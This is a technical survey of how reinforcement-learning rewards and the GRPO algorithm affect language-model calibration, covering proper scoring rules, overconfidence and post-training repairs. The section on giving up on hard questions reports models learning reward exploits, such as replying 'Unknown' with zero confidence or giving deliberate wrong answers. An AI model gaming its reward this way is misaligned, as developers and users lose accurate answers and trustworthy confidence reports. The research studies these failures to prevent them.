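| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Correctness − Brier | Correctness − 2 × Brier | Correctness + log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.40 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
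| 0.80 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

With the log score, an honest attempt has a higher expected reward than a deliberate error only when the chance of being right is above about 0.65. Giving the log score a smaller weight lowers this threshold but can't remove it, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper score with bounded penalties never favors a deliberate error over an honest attempt if the reward for being right is large enough. The plain log score doesn't meet the bounded-penalty condition.

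Clipping bounds the log score by setting a minimum and a maximum for the confidence that enters the formula. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the lowest possible confidence was 1/202, or about 0.5%. With a weight of 1/log 202, or about 0.19, a right answer at that confidence earns 0 and a wrong one earns slightly less, so the model can't gain by giving a wrong answer. The weight must be small as well, because with a weight of 1 the right answer would earn −4.3 while the wrong one would earn about 0.

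Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the tests with stated error penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Every reward that meets the weak form of the three conditions is a weighted combination of these tests at different thresholds, plus constants that don't favour wrong answers.

### Giving up on hard questions

To see whether models exploit unsafe rewards, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets. One was a modified HotpotQA similar to that of Damani's team, in which easy questions kept both necessary paragraphs, medium ones kept one and hard ones kept neither. The table gives accuracy after training:

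| Reward | Modified HotpotQA: easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath: hard | BigMath: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness − Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
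| Correctness + 0.19 × log score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 42.6% | 31.4% |

The log score alone also reduced accuracy to almost zero on every dataset. On modified HotpotQA, the doubled Brier penalty reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, compared with correctness-only training. The theory predicts this larger drop on hard questions. Late in training, some replies were simply "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. The safe rewards in the table reduced accuracy little or not at all.

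The results for the two maths datasets are harder to explain. Under the doubled penalty, the model gave up on all of DeepMath, including the easier problems, but its accuracy on BigMath barely changed. Tan and colleagues leave open when this behaviour emerges. One possible explanation is that a model that can't yet distinguish the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong has to treat them all alike, so the outcome depends on its average accuracy. With correctness-only training, that average was about 45% on DeepMath and 42% on modified HotpotQA, below the doubled penalty's threshold of 50%. It was about 68% on BigMath and 66% on the original HotpotQA, where accuracy also barely changed. The same division fits the results for the log score with a weight of 1, whose threshold is about 65%.

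Models don't always learn the exploit during training, though. Damani and colleagues also combined correctness with the log score, and their larger model still answered 59.5% of HotpotQA questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.07. It did learn the exploit on an artificial task, in which it saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. With the log score, it almost always gave the invalid answer −1 with a confidence of 0. It made real predictions when trained with the Brier score, and was right 34.4% of the time with an ECE of 0.02.

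A developer may want a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong. Tan and colleagues suggest subtracting *f*(*t*) from the reward for a right answer and *g*(*t*) from the reward for a wrong one, and they describe *t* as the probability below which abstaining is better than trying. For the reward based on the Brier score, however, that probability is 2*t*, because an honest attempt earns (*p* − *t*)² and an abstention that counts as a wrong answer with zero confidence earns *t*². A developer who wants a threshold of 30% would therefore need to set *t* to 0.15.

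### Leaning towards over- or underconfidence

Safe rewards can still differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence and underconfidence. Tan and colleagues arrange a family of them on a spectrum, from those more lenient towards overconfidence to those more lenient towards underconfidence. RLCR is in the middle, and a "Brier-log hybrid" is at the underconfident end. The hybrid gives a reward of *q* for a right answer and *q* + log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one.

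Suppose the true probability is 0.6 and the model is off by 0.2 in either direction. The expected reward it loses is:

| Reward | Loss from reporting 0.8 | Loss from reporting 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Correctness − Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.065 | 0.043 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 |

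The pattern follows from the function *h*, whose size at each confidence level determines how heavily an error there is penalized. For the Brier score, *h* is constant. The "overconfidence" rewards make it larger near 0, so reporting too low is penalized more, while the "underconfidence" rewards make it larger near 1.

Reporting the true probability is optimal under every reward in the table except correctness-only, where the report doesn't affect the reward, but training with these rewards produced different biases. Models trained with rewards nearer the overconfident end were generally more overconfident, across several datasets and three small models. The main exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many replies had an invalid format. Leniency towards overconfidence may not be the only cause, because Overconfidence-1000 penalises errors in both directions so lightly that an already overconfident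 model gains little reward by changing.

A heavier penalty for overconfidence can also reduce accuracy. The Brier-log hybrid passes the safety test, but Qwen2.5-3B trained with it got only 29% of the hard DeepMath problems right, compared with 42% under correctness-only training. One possible reason is that the test assumes honest reports, while models usually start out overconfident. If a model states 90% confidence on a question it gets right 30% of the time, its expected reward is −0.27 under RLCR and −0.71 under the hybrid, so it would do better to give up under either. Lowering its confidence to 30% would be better still, but the model may learn to give up first.

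### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a log score with no reward for correctness and still avoids the collapse. The model first answers the question, and the training procedure then holds that answer fixed. In a separate step, the model states a confidence from 0 to 10, and only this step earns a reward. The model therefore can't gain by choosing a wrong answer, just as a forecaster can't improve a score by changing the weather. The method clips the score to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

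On TriviaQA, this training cut the ECE of Llama 3 8B from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. In the same comparison, PPO-M and PPO-C, the two repairs for preference training that Leng and colleagues proposed, gave ECEs of 0.326 and 0.361. A separate classifier that used the model's internal state had a slightly lower ECE, 0.019, but also a lower AUROC, 0.82. The method reduced ECE less for other models, from 0.362 to 0.130 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.321 to 0.092 for Gemma 2 9B.

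Because the method never rewards right answers, a developer who also wants better answers has to train for them separately. Damani and colleagues trained a model for correctness first, then used the Brier score to train only its analysis and confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 when they rewarded correctness and calibration together. They suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point, perhaps because its outputs have become less varied.

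Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested their TriviaQA-trained Llama on two unfamiliar datasets. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the training lowered ECE from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, it raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.64 but left ECE about the same (0.282 before, 0.293 after). RLCR likewise improved the ranking of answers on CommonsenseQA but left the confidence levels far from the model's accuracy.

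## A proper reward distorted by the training algorithm

A strictly proper reward makes the true probability the best report, but training can still lead a model to a different one if the algorithm rescales the rewards before using them to update the model's weights. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard algorithm for training reasoning models, does this.

### How GRPO rescales rewards

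GRPO samples several replies to the same question and scores each one. A reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The algorithm makes replies with positive advantages more likely and replies with negative ones less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Subtracting the mean shows which replies scored above the model's usual level for that question, and dividing by the standard deviation keeps updates similar in size across questions.

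Suppose four replies to the same yes-or-no question put the probability of "yes" at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and each reply's reward is the negative of its Brier score. The true probability is 0.7, meaning that 70% of the questions the model can't distinguish from this one turn out "yes".

| Report | Reward minus mean, if it happens | Reward minus mean, if it doesn't | Average without division | Average with division |
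|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.085 | 0.215 | 0.005 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | −0.015 | 0.085 | 0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.035 | −0.065 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | 0.38 |

Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards gives a report of 0.9 the highest average advantage, instead of the honest report. The standard deviation is 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it doesn't. The division therefore makes the advantages about 18 times as large if the event happens, but only about 6 times as large if it doesn't, which is when overconfidence is penalised.

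Subtracting the mean does not cause this harm. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that, on average, it only multiplies every advantage by the same factor, which is three quarters for a group of four. The update is therefore unbiased except in size, meaning that on average it points in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. A proper reward puts the optimum at the true probability, but training reliably moves toward that optimum only if the update is also unbiased in this sense.

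Even subtracting the mean is safe only if each reply's reward is independent of the other replies in its group. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to give survey answers in the same proportions as people do, using a reward that penalised duplicate answers within a group. They used groups of two and subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error against the human proportions rose from 0.20 to 0.49. An estimator that also credited each reply for its effect on the other's reward cut the error to 0.08.

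### Two experiments with the log score

Bereket and Leskovec first tested GRPO on synthetic data, where they knew the true probabilities. They put 10,000 yes-or-no questions into 20 categories, gave each category a random probability of "yes", and drew the answers from those probabilities. In place of a language model, they trained a table that held, for each category, the probability of reporting each whole percentage from 1 to 99. The reward was the log score.

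In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted the results of real biological experiments. For each question, it predicted whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a certain pattern of gene activity in the cell. The test questions covered genes that were not in the training questions.

| Algorithm | Synthetic: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | Genes: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
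| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other replies in the group, and PPO subtracts a second model's prediction of the reward. Neither divides by the group's standard deviation in these experiments, and the models trained with each method reported well-calibrated probabilities.

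On the synthetic data, GRPO pushed the reported probability to 99% for every category with a true probability above 50% and to 1% for every category below 50%. This explains the results in the table. If true probabilities are evenly spread, a forecaster who reports only 1% and 99% has an ECE of about 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.75. Accuracy doesn't fall, because every report stays on the correct side of 50%. But a category with a 55% chance of "yes" gets the same report as one with a 95% chance, so no later correction of the reports can separate the two.

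Bereket and Leskovec also ruled out clipping as the cause of the miscalibration. GRPO and PPO usually clip their updates, which limits how much the model can change in one step but also introduces a bias. With the division, the ECE on synthetic data was 0.239 whether they clipped heavily, lightly or not at all.

The gene result shows the calibration a model ends up with after long GRPO training more than the best calibration GRPO can reach. The reward on validation questions started falling early in the GRPO run, but the researchers tested the model from the same late point in training as the version without division. Stopping earlier would probably have given a lower ECE.

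### How overconfidence feeds on itself

Let *r*(*q*, 1) be the reward for reporting *q* if the event happens and *r*(*q*, 0) the reward if it doesn't. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the model's average rewards in those two cases, and σ₁ and σ₀ the standard deviations. For a true probability *p*, Bereket and Leskovec approximate the average GRPO advantage as

*p*[*r*(*q*, 1) − μ₁]/σ₁ + (1 − *p*)[*r*(*q*, 0) − μ₀]/σ₀.

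The division therefore weights the outcomes by 1/σ₁ and 1/σ₀. This multiplies the odds of the optimal report by the ratio of the weights, σ₀/σ₁, just as a developer who counts positive cases three times multiplies those odds by three. Unlike the developer's weights, these depend on the model's current reports, so they change during training.

At the start, if the reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two standard deviations are equal and the update is nearly correct. Training then gathers the reports around the true probability. Under any smooth, strictly proper score, a small change in a report near *q* affects the reward *q*/(1 − *q*) times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. Once the reports are close together, σ₀/σ₁ is therefore about *q*/(1 − *q*), which is the odds of the current report. GRPO then pushes the model towards

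target odds = true odds × current odds.

If the true probability is 0.7, the true odds are 2.33. When the reports reach 0.7, the target odds are 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.4, a probability of 0.84. When they reach 0.84, the target is 0.93. Each gain in confidence reduces the weight on the outcome that would penalize it, so the reports keep rising until they reach the highest value allowed. If the true probability is below one half, the reports fall in the same way to the lowest value allowed.

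Bereket and Leskovec ran their experiments with the log score and found the same bias in calculations with the Brier score. They suspect that the bias affects strictly proper scores generally. The ratio *q*/(1 − *q*) supports this, because it is the same for every smooth, strictly proper score.

### The effective target

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to questions with any number of outcomes. If outcome *k* has true probability *p*ₖ, and the model's rewards have standard deviation σₖ when that outcome occurs, GRPO pushes the reports towards

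*p*ₖ/σₖ, divided by the sum of this ratio over all outcomes.

In practice, GRPO adds a small constant to each σₖ to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose two outcomes have true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.3. The ratios of probability to standard deviation are 7 and 1, so the effective target for the first outcome is 7/8, or 0.875. The four replies in the earlier table had standard deviations in almost the same proportion, which is why 0.9 did best.

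The effective target equals the true probabilities only if all the standard deviations are equal. It is overconfident if the likelier outcomes have smaller standard deviations, but it can also be underconfident. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for the 70% outcome and 0.1 for the 30% outcome, the target for the 70% outcome is only 0.54. This could happen early in training, while most reports are still around one third. With three outcomes, the most likely outcome may not have the highest target. True probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 give targets of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27.

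The result gives only the direction of the next update. It doesn't show where training ends, because the standard deviations change as the model does. It also assumes that every reply in a group relies on the same evidence, but the agents that Ye and colleagues trained each ran their own searches. The result is exact only for very large groups.

Small groups still have this problem. In a group of two, the division turns any pair of unequal rewards into advantages of 1 and −1. If the event has a 70% chance, the higher report gets the higher reward 70% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.4, even if the reports are 0.98 and 0.99. The model therefore has the same incentive to exaggerate as a forecaster in a contest where only the winner gets a prize.

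### Forecasting agents trained both ways

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search a news archive and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. The archive showed only articles published by the forecast date. To test the division, they trained the model with and without it under two rewards, and then scored 3,188 forecasts from each version. They used the multi-class Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for all the outcomes and runs from 0 to 2:

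| Reward | Division | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The division worsened both scores under both rewards. Invalid forecasts received the worst possible score and account for roughly half of the difference in Brier score between the two Brier-trained versions. The log-trained versions both produced few invalid forecasts, in about equal numbers, so invalid forecasts affect that comparison less.

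When Ye and colleagues compared only the forecasts that were valid in both versions, removing the division still improved the scores significantly. The differences in accuracy were not significant (*p* = 0.099 with the Brier reward and 0.114 with the log reward). The division mostly harmed calibration by making the models too confident.

An earlier forecasting experiment gave a similar result. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on Polymarket questions with a Brier reward. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. Many of the forecasts from the model trained with the division were exactly 0 or 1. But the model trained without the division sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish. In a larger run,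 Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text.

### When the division hides the stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues proposed telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer, so that it can decide whether to answer. The division makes it hard to train a model to do this. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, put a confidence threshold in each prompt and penalised wrong answers by the amount Kalai's scheme sets for that threshold.

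Suppose six of eight replies are right and two are wrong. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9, but after the division, right answers have an advantage of 0.58 and wrong ones −1.73 in both cases. Whenever a group contains only two different rewards, the advantages depend on how many replies got each one, not on the size of the penalty. In groups that contained right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, the advantages still depended partly on the threshold, but such groups were rare.

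When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with the division, it abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. Without it, abstention rose from about 19% at a threshold of 0.1 to 49% at 0.9, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. But without the division, the largest penalties made training unstable, so the researchers gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds as training went on. When they applied the full scaling from the start, the model again failed to distinguish the thresholds.

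### When the division is harmless or useful

With a correctness-only reward, dividing by the standard deviation mostly changes how much each question counts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that rewards vary least on very easy and very hard questions, so the division gives those questions extra weight. They proposed Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO without the division, to remove this bias. For large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that the division changes the objective from the success rate *s* to 2 arcsin √*s*. Both are highest when the model is always right, so the optimum stays the same.

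The division can also help training. *Learning to Correct* (2026) found that models using it learned a maze task from fewer samples. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. The model used the correct format in 76% of its replies with the division and in none without it, although average accuracy was almost the same (30% and 29%). A developer who trains a model to report probabilities may therefore need another way to keep training stable. One option is to divide all the advantages in a batch of questions by the same number, which changes the size of the update but hardly affects the relative weight of the outcomes.

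Even with an unbiased update, different proper rewards can produce different calibration. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on news events with five strictly proper scores. They left out the division and the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, because both would shift the optimum. On 965 new questions, the ECE was 0.110 before training. After training, it was 0.043 with the log score, 0.057 with the Brier score, and 0.095 with a score that concentrates its penalties on errors near 50% and so gives a model little incentive to correct its reports near 0 or 1. Most of these figures come from a single training run per score, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

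## Restoring calibration after training

Many developers start from a finished model and can't change the objective or the algorithm that produced it. If different true probabilities still lead to different reports, they can use a formula to convert the reports back to the true probabilities. If training has made the model give the same report for different true probabilities, they need another source of information about which answers are right.

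### One temperature for a whole model

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tried the simplest repair, dividing the model's scores by a temperature, in a quick experiment. Their RLHF model looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several unrelated tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature couldn't undo.

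A single temperature works only if training sharpened the model's probabilities by the same amount on every kind of question. Suppose a base model gives a well-calibrated probability of 0.7 to one answer in physics and another in law. If preference training triples the log-odds on physics questions but multiplies them by only 1.25 on law questions, the probabilities become 0.93 and 0.74. A temperature of 2 lowers these to 0.78 and 0.63, so the model stays overconfident in physics and becomes underconfident in law. This may be why a temperature of 2.5 helped Llama-2-Chat in some MMLU subjects and harmed it in others.

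*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* tested four preference-trained models on multiple-choice exams. It fitted the temperature either on similar exam questions or on Alpaca, the set of general instructions and replies:

| Model | ECE before | Temperature fitted on exam questions | Temperature fitted on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
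| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

Fitting the temperature on exam questions improved every model's calibration, while fitting it on Alpaca made two models' calibration worse. This is probably because the best temperature for predicting the wording of a helpful reply has little to do with how often the model picks the right option.

*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) replaces the single temperature with one that varies with the input and finds this most useful for models trained with RLHF.

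### Fine-tuning on questions with known answers

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, retrain the model instead. They attribute its overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model that has learned to favor one reply in every pair also favors one option in every multiple-choice question, whether or not that option is correct.

Xiao and colleagues divide models into two groups using an accuracy threshold, the highest accuracy that a model of a given design can have with an expected calibration error (ECE) of exactly zero. A model below the threshold is "calibratable", meaning that it could reach zero ECE without losing accuracy. A model above it is "non-calibratable" and would have to lose some accuracy to reach zero ECE. If the threshold were 60%, a model with 55% accuracy would be calibratable, but one with 80% accuracy would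 not. Xiao and colleagues don't know how to compute the threshold for a real model, so they infer a model's group from how it responds to training.

The threshold limits only what retraining the weights can achieve. A separate program could still reach an ECE of zero with the base-rate trick, by attaching 80% confidence to every answer from the 80% accurate model.

For calibratable models, Xiao and colleagues propose calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT). They train the model on 3,000 exam questions, minimising cross-entropy on the letter of the correct option. An extra term for calibration error made little difference, so they left it out of the reported version. CFT is therefore ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a strictly proper score. It works because the model is scored on whether an answer is right rather than on whether a rater prefers it, as in DPO.

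A second version, RCFT, also trains the model to predict the text of the questions, which raised accuracy so much that Xiao and colleagues classed the resulting models as non-calibratable. RCFT therefore keeps the calibration term. At each round, RCFT groups the questions by the model's confidence, measures accuracy in each group, and pulls the model's top probability towards that accuracy. A model trained only on this term ended up guessing at random, with 25% accuracy and almost no calibration error.

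| Model | ECE: before | One temperature | CFT | RCFT | Accuracy: before | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% |

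CFT had the lowest ECE for all four models and slightly raised their accuracy. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the models' ordinary replies mostly kept their quality. CFT also lowered ECE on ARC-Challenge, a science exam absent from the training data, though scaling by a single temperature lowered it about as much for Llama and more for Vicuna. RCFT was only about as accurate as CFT on that exam, so much of its large accuracy gain elsewhere may be specific to the training datasets.

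The result has not held up well in later work. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, which shares several authors with the 2025 paper, applied CFT to the same four models and found an ECE of about 0.24 for each, even on exam questions like those in training. Accuracy rose by 5 to 12 percentage points, compared with 1 to 4 in the original experiments. The models in the later runs may have been trained harder on a small set of questions and become overconfident by memorising them, as image classifiers do. When the researchers trained the models on one set of free-form trivia questions and tested them on another, CFT left the average calibration error at 0.111, above the 0.085 of the unrepaired models.

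The 2026 paper proposes a different repair, CALM, which spreads out the model's probabilities as far as it can while still fitting the training answers. After training on Alpaca, CALM lowered ECE on the exams for all four models. For Mistral, ECE fell from 0.335 to 0.082, but accuracy also fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Spreading out probabilities doesn't depend on whether the answers are right, so this part of the objective can correct overconfidence but can't keep the model from becoming underconfident.

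### When the reports no longer differ

If correctness-only training has led a model to state 100% confidence in nearly every answer, a correction based only on that number can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The developer needs answers marked right or wrong, and an input that still differs between the right and wrong ones, such as the question, the reasoning, the token probabilities or the model's internal state.

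One option is to leave the model unchanged and train a separate predictor of whether its answers are right. Ma and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-8B after correctness-only training. Their predictor, a small neural network, took token log-probabilities as input and learned from the share of right answers in repeated runs. On maths problems it had an ECE of 0.271 and an AUROC of 0.575. They conclude that the training had distorted the model too much for this kind of repair. But the model's own token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.749, so the predictor failed to extract useful information that was still there. Bani-Harouni and colleagues got much better results on TriviaQA with a predictor that read the model's internal state.

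Predictors also have trouble with kinds of question they weren't trained on. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) used maths problems to train a predictor for their own version of Qwen3-8B. The predictor's AUROC was 0.83 on maths tests but only 0.57 on other subjects.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

The other option is to train the model itself to state better-calibrated confidences. Ma and colleagues do this with decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO). The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence from 0 to 1. The answer gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence gets a separate reward, which increases as the confidence gets closer to a target.

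The target is halfway between the reply's result and the accuracy of the group of replies to the same question. If six of eight replies are right, the group's accuracy is 0.75, so the target is 0.875 for a right reply and 0.375 for a wrong one. Group accuracy is a less noisy estimate of the chance of success than a single result. If the true chance is 0.7, a single result has a variance of 0.21, while the average of eight has a variance of about 0.026.

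The algorithm then computes one advantage from each reward. It uses the answer's advantage to update only the probabilities of the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence's advantage to update only those of the confidence tokens. Because of this masked gradient, a model can't improve its confidence reward by learning to give wrong answers on purpose. The separation isn't complete, because the same weights produce both parts of the reply.

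On five sets of maths problems, DCPO reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence from 0.435 before training to 0.128. The combined reward, correctness minus the Brier score, reduced it to 0.139. The two methods differed more in accuracy, which was 60.8% with DCPO and 56.5% with the combined reward. Correctness-only training gave 60.4% accuracy, or 57.4% when the experimenters also asked the model to state its confidence, which training had not required.

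### Does a combined reward cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that combined rewards lose accuracy because raising accuracy conflicts with improving calibration. Suppose a model is right half the time, and states 95% confidence on average when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. Making right replies more common raises its average confidence, but better calibration seems to require lower confidence. They prove more generally that if a model is overconfident, and more confident when right than when wrong, the update that raises accuracy points partly in the opposite direction from the update that improves calibration.

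The proof, however, holds accuracy fixed while working out how to reduce the calibration error, even though the error also depends on accuracy. In the example, raising accuracy from 50% to 60% lifts average confidence only from 90% to 91%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 31. If the calibration error is the squared gap, and the calculation includes the change in accuracy, the measure of agreement between the two updates becomes

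2(*C* − *A*)(*V* − *K*),

where *C* is average confidence, *A* is accuracy, *V* is the variance of correctness (1 or 0) and *K* is its covariance with confidence. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so *K* can't exceed *V*. For an overconfident model the result is therefore never negative, and the conflict disappears.

Two reward terms can have the same optimum even if they pull the weights in opposite directions during training. If the reward is correctness minus the Brier score, its expected value is highest when the model gives its best answer and states the true probability that the answer is right. An overconfident model can reach this optimum by keeping its answers and lowering its stated confidence.

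Still, the loss of accuracy shows up in several experiments, including those of Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*:

| Experiment | Model | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, correctness − Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, five maths tests | Qwen3-8B | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B | 36.3% | 28.8% |
| Lee and Lee, six maths tests | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% |
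| Lee and Lee, six maths tests | Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 59.5% | 52.1% |
| Yang and colleagues, three text tests | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.3% | 64.4% |
| Yang and colleagues, three text tests | Llama 3.2 3B | 48.9% | 46.7% |
| Tan and colleagues, easy DeepMath problems | Qwen2.5-3B | 53.1% | 51.1% |

Accuracy usually falls by one or two points, but it fell by about seven for two of the Llama models. On subjects other than maths, though, Lee and Lee's Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the combined reward (51.0%) than with the correctness-only reward (47.2%).

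Since the optimal answers are the same under both rewards, the loss of accuracy must arise during training, before the model reaches the optimum. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be partly responsible. If all eight replies to a question are wrong, a correctness-only reward gives them equal scores and the model learns nothing from them. Under the combined reward, their scores differ slightly with their confidence. If the confidences are spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.20, the division turns these small differences into advantages ranging from about +1.4 to −1.7, larger than the ±1 that right and wrong replies receive in an evenly split group. Those advantages apply to the whole reply, so they reinforce whatever reasoning happened to accompany lower confidence. Ma and colleagues observed larger swings in the size of the updates under the combined reward than under DCPO, which would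 fit this explanation. Tan and colleagues left out the division and lost little accuracy with the combined reward.

Masking would confine that noise to the confidence tokens. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. So their method may well help, even though their explanation is doubtful.

### Absolute error against a group

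DCPO's confidence reward is −|confidence − target|. Tan and colleagues point out that this is not a proper scoring rule, although the theorem Ma and colleagues offer in support of DCPO assumes one. The effect depends on the target, because a model minimises expected absolute error by reporting the target's median, whereas it would minimise expected squared error by reporting the mean.

The median of a single result is always 0 or 1, which is why the absolute-error penalty in Sahoo's proposal rewards overconfidence. Group accuracy clusters around the true probability, so its median is close to the truth. The table gives the optimal report for a model that can't tell which of its replies to a question are right:

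| True probability | Target: one result | Target: accuracy of 8 replies | Target: half each, very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |

With eight replies in a group, the accuracy can take only nine values, so every true probability between about 0.68 and 0.80 leads to a report of 0.75. DCPO's blended target makes reports too extreme in both directions, and the report jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 as the true probability passes one half. With a very large group, this distortion can be reversed because each true probability still leads to a different report. Using squared error instead would make the true probability the optimal report in every column.

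The experiments don't follow this ranking. ECE was 0.138 with single results as the target, 0.128 with the blend and 0.209 with group accuracy alone, which should have given the best calibration of the three. The model trained on group accuracy was well calibrated on MATH-500 (0.038) but not on the much harder AIME 2025 contest (0.433). Group accuracy gives every reply to a question the same target, so it doesn't train the model to distinguish correct attempts from wrong ones, which may matter most on hard problems.

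### Confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, asks the model for two numbers, its confidence *a* in the answer and its confidence *r* in the reasoning. The reward is correctness minus the Brier score, minus a further penalty. For a right answer, the penalty is λ₁(*a* − *r*)², which discourages a gap between the two confidences. For a wrong answer, it is λ₂*r*², which discourages confidence in the reasoning behind that answer.

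If both weights equal λ and the answer is right with probability *p*, the best reasoning confidence is *r* = *pa*, and the best answer confidence is

*a* = *p*/(1 + λ*p*(1 − *p*)).

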